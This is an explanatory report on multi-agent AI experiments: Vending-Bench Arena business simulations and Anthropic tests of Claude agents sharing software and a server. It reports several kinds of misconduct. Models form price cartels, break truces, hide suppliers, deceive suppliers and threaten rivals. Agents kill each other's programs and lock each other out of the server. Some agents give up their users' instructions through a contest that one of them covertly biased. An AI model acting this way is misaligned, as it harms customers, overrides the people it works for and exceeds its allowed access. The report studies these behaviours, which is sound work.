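Sol gains $38.10 on the first day by undercutting its rivals. If both rivals match its price from the second day, Sol earns only 30 cents a day less than under the agreement, so cancelling the gain would take 127 days. Matching the price protects the rivals' sales but hardly punishes Sol. A price war at $1.60 would cancel the gain within three days, though each rival would also lose $16.50 a day. In a real run, a machine might sell out, which would reduce the gain from undercutting.

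TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the six runs, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After breaking one of its agreements with Kimi K3, Opus 5 told Kimi K3 nothing for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. As in the sharing game, the breach was more profitable because it was discovered late, although Kimi K3 could presumably have found out sooner by checking its rivals' prices.

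The totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made, because a model that makes more of them has more chances to break one. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. The totals also don't separate a first breach from a response to one. For example, Opus 5's cut to $2.14 technically broke the agreement, but only after Sol had already broken it.

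### Agreements that ought to fail

The sharing game has no customers, so everyone in it gains when both agents cooperate. A price cartel, however, moves money from customers to sellers. Under Sol's proposal, a customer would have paid $2.15 for a drink that the sellers bought for $1.50. In a price war at $1.60, the customer would have saved 55 cents. Sol broke the agreement for its own benefit, but customers also benefit when a cartel breaks down.

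In a run that Andon Labs described in May, Claude Opus 4.8 joined a price-fixing agreement that lasted. It raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also often threatened a price war against partners that stopped charging the agreed price. In one message, it told a rival that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves", so the rival would run out of money first. Here, the threat of retaliation seen in the sharing game protects an agreement that harms customers.

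Hiding a cheap supplier weakens competition and hurts customers, because rivals that pay more for their stock can't charge as little. Customers would be better off if the models shared their suppliers but broke their price agreements. Making agents more reliable partners therefore isn't always an improvement, since it would also make a cartel last longer.

Opus 5's plan to divide up the products would also have harmed customers, because each model would have faced no competition on its own products. The Sherman Act bans dividing a market as well as fixing prices, so Opus 5's legal objection to the second price floor also applied to its own proposal.

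### Who made the most money

Opus 5 earned an average of $11,182 when it played alone and about $7,000 in the Arena, where it came second. Several press reports, including TechRepublic's and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), wrongly say that it earned the $11,182 in competition with other models. The table lists the two kinds of score separately for the July and September tests.

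| Model | Average playing alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| *July* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 |
| *September* | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

The July balances for the Arena come from TechFeed's summary of another site's article, so they are less certain than the September figures, which Andon Labs published itself.

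Opus 5 broke far more truces than Sol but earned slightly less. Across the six runs, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won. Similarly, Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in its five Arena runs, and it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted Fable 5's invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 refused them all.

GPT-5.5 had already beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in earlier Arena games with fairer tactics. It quoted real prices when negotiating with suppliers and refunded every customer who complained about a faulty item. Opus 4.7 invented competing offers and refunded none of the customers who complained. However, GPT-5.5 also took part in some price cartels in those games.

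Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or power-seeking it had reported in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Claude model. Opus 4.8 also fixed prices less often than they had. But it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Its poor trading was probably a bigger reason than its milder conduct. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty.

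None of the three models in the September test colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The three models finished with a combined total of about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the July group. The groups consisted of different models, so the comparison can't show that avoiding cartels makes more money, but a group can evidently do well without one. All three September models still deceived suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals.

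### How far to trust these results

The instructions encourage ruthlessness. Each model is told that it will "be judged solely" on its bank account balance, and earlier models were also told to do whatever it takes to maximize it. An agent told to obey the law and deal fairly might well behave differently. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal ranged from Opus 5, which colluded in every game, to Opus 5.5, which never colluded.

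The models may also behave as they do because they know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". However, it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson accepts that the models knew, but argues that nobody has shown that they separate games from reality as people do.

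Awareness of a test can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it might be punished, and in one case wrote that collusion was "probably against the rules". When it did collude, it first considered whether a rival might report it and concluded that the rules allowed price coordination. If the management had fined cartels, Opus 4.8 might therefore have behaved differently, much as fines for withholding sustained cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' games.

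According to TechFeed, Anthropic said when it released Opus 5 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That finding and the Arena's can both be right, because Anthropic relied on standard audits, while the Arena combines a profit motive, rivals and weak oversight. A low average rate of deception doesn't rule out a high rate under those conditions.

Andon Labs ran only five games in June, six in July and four in September. It also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's. According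 to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers treat Vending-Bench as a source of individual observations, not as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

Andon Labs chooses which messages to publish from the thousands in each run, and it sells evaluations of this kind to AI developers. Striking misconduct attracts attention, so the published excerpts are probably not typical. Scores reported elsewhere are not always independent. For example, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its results from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

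In September, Andon Labs said it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes about prices, which models often make. A count of broken truces needs a similar rule for telling a breach from a response to one.

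## Claude agents on shared software

The models in Vending-Bench Arena were competitors, so each could profit from keeping a supplier secret. The August 2026 Anthropic report that contained the hidden-profile test also describes two experiments in which copies of a Claude model worked on the same software. In one, the agents shared a goal and gained nothing by keeping their work to themselves. In the other, their instructions made it impossible for all of them to succeed.

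### Working apart to avoid conflicts

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Each group ran for 12 hours on one of five models.

To change the game, an agent opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add its new code to the main version. Merging the request makes the code part of the game. If two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, their requests conflict, and someone has to reconcile them.

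Anthropic measured cooperation in two ways:

- The *merged fraction* is the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end.
- *Code sharing* is the proportion of a file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is its average over all its files, and the files of which it wrote more count for more.

An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0, and one that wrote only a tenth of each scores 0.9. Both measures are necessary because agents can merge all their work by never editing the same file, or edit the same files and merge almost nothing.

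The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files, but the agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few. The fraction of their pull requests that was merged fell steeply as the groups grew, probably because the number of pairs of agents that could conflict rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

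Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. These agents avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its requests while working in shared files. Its code sharing was high only compared with the other models'.

No agent in these groups was hostile or withheld anything, since all the merged code was open to every agent. Yet agents that never build on each other's work get little more from cooperation than agents that withhold. If reconciling a partner's changes with its own takes more effort than the benefit justifies, an agent does better alone. So an agent can't conclude that its partners have refused to help just because they never touch its files.

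Telling the agents how to organise made little difference. Anthropic tried one prompt that prescribed types of team, such as programmers and play testers, and another that made one agent the chief executive. The games were bad with every prompt, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Sonnet 5's better coordination did not produce a good game, so the two measures show how the agents worked together but not whether working together was worthwhile.

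Coordination is easier when agents don't depend on each other's work. In another test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. They built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search. Inside those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same computation.

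By contrast, OpenAI agents involved in a July break-in at the company Hugging Face widely shared what they found, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluator METR.

### Three agents and one server

In the conflict experiment, Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

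No agent withheld a component at the start. The agents hadn't agreed to share anything or asked each other for anything. The experiment is therefore evidence about how agents retaliate and make peace, but not about why they withhold.

Suppose one agent installs a version written in Rust and later finds a Go version running instead. The Go agent has only done what its user asked, but the Rust agent sees that someone has undone its work. If the Rust agent restores its version, the Go agent has the same evidence against it. In the experiment, all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The result resembled the retaliation cycles that one mistake starts between two tit-for-tat players, except that the agents had all carried out their instructions correctly.

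These agents went further than tit-for-tat, which only copies the other side's last move. They shut down each other's programs, automated the attacks, disguised their own programs, and in many runs took away the others' access to the server. Reinstalling a program works only until the next agent replaces it, so an agent determined to finish has a reason to look for a more lasting fix. One Mythos Preview agent thought that removing the others' access would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

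In the sharing game, an agent that withholds has to expect its partner to withhold in return. Here, the first agent to lock the others out could also prevent them from retaliating, so each agent had a reason to act early.

Anthropic had seen something similar outside the experiment. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that a fault sometimes started several agents in the same folder while they were solving maths problems. The agents had to share files and a limited number of requests to a service. Many of them stopped each other's programs and tried to protect their own. Some wrongly blamed an automatic safety filter, so they misjudged both the source of the attacks and the motive. The company found only one such incident in its monitoring.

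### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by their final outcome:

- *Force*: One agent locked the others out.
- *Passivity*: All but one agent gave up and refused to continue the fight.
- *Truce*: All three agreed to a resolution, for example by standing down.
- *Not settled*: The conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

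A run counts as a truce even if the agents used force before agreeing to it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done, and all three agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often lock other agents out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. The 98% is good evidence that Mythos 5 can repair a conflict, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 avoids conflict.

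### What came before a truce

In the runs that ended well, agents first realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intent. Many then apologised in text files or in notes accompanying code changes. They removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict, and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

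Contrite tit-for-tat fails when both agents believe they are innocent. The three agents solved this problem by comparing their instructions and recognising that these conflicted. They no longer had to agree on who had started the fight, because the first move had not been a breach.

Removing a harmful program is also better evidence of good intentions than an apology alone, because the other agents can check that the program is gone and the agent that removed it has given up some protection. Similarly, in Yao and colleagues' production game, the partner gave up profit after betraying the other agent, which then went back to cooperating.

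But the experiment doesn't show that apologies caused the truces. Anthropic did not compare runs with and without apologies, or report how many apologies failed. An agent may apologise because it has already decided to stop fighting. It also helped that the three agents were copies of one model, because when one was ready to make peace, the other two were probably close to ready as well. If a Mythos 5 agent removed its defences in front of two Opus 4.6 agents, they might lock it out.

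Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model accounts for the others' goals and likely reactions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. Success may also depend on whether a model stops and defers to a human when it should.

Suspicion is sometimes useful, though. Anthropic also tested whether an agent would notice that one of its sources was lying. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy in choosing routes, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The parts agent in the first section could detect withholding in a similar way, by checking a second price list that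 might include the supplier its partner left out.

### What the users lost

At most one of the three users could get the program in the language they had asked for. If the agents stop and call a human, someone with the authority to choose the language can do so. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest among themselves, which the best-performing language would win.

The Rust agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It reasoned that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won in that example, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions. A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), takes its title from this problem.

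An agent can have a good reason to accept even a biased contest. Suppose finishing the job is worth 1 to each agent, all three are equally likely to win a fight, and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by d. An agent then expects 1/3 − d from fighting and p from the contest, where p is its chance of winning the contest. If d is 0.2, it should accept any contest it has more than about a 13% chance of winning.

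This doesn't explain why the losers kept their word. After losing, an agent gets nothing by conceding and would still expect 0.13 from a fight. The losers conceded even though no outsider was enforcing the result. This preserved the truce but left two users without what they had asked for. The agents had traded away something that belonged to their users, who had not agreed to the contest.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that it is now important to ask how readily an agent abandons its own task for a group's. He reports that OpenAI partly blames the deference among its agents in the Hugging Face incident on training them to work under a coordinating agent. Competitive training may instead make agents fight harder for their own goals.

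The vending tests offer some evidence for this. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the lies and cartels in those tests to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and they disappeared in Opus 4.8, which didn't get that training. Andon Labs did find Opus 4.8 less deceptive than the models before it, but it still joined a price cartel, so "disappeared" is too strong. Anderson's broader worry seems justified that making agents harder to exploit may worsen conflicts and that training them to cooperate may lead them to collude.

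### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once in an early version of the game-building test, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. When it asked a group of agents to work together and each make something impressive, over half chose one of the same two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Agents that build the same things have little to trade, because a component is most useful to a partner that doesn't already have it.

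Anthropic's agents sharply reduced their own rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma where they all defected at the same time. Two agents that always choose alike can only get the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) or the lower payoff for mutual defection (P), so defecting gains them nothing.

Such a pair would return to cooperating under win-stay, lose-shift, but not under tit-for-tat or permanent retaliation. Anthropic doesn't report how many games it ran or when the agents defected, so both agents could have been reacting to an approaching last round.

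In a pricing game, the same similarity may have helped agents collude against their customers. Between three and eight agents sold goods that they each bought for 10, with instructions to maximize their own profits. When they had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

In theory, a cartel is harder to sustain when it has more members. Suppose n sellers split the customers equally at the agreed price, and a seller that charges slightly less gets them all. Its profit that round is n times its usual share. If the others respond by cutting the price to cost for good, the formula from the first section gives a threshold of

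δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its two rivals in Vending-Bench Arena immediately after they agreed on a price. The sellers in Anthropic's game were also profit-maximizing agents, but if they were copies that tended to make the same choices, one was unlikely to undercut the others alone.

The agents also matched prices to the penny when they could communicate only through a public list of prices. A public list makes undercutting easy to see, so the others can respond in the next round. Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with the same costs and the same way of reasoning might independently choose the same price, and competition would also produce equal prices, close to 10. The games with a private channel provide stronger evidence, because the agents wrote down what they were agreeing to.
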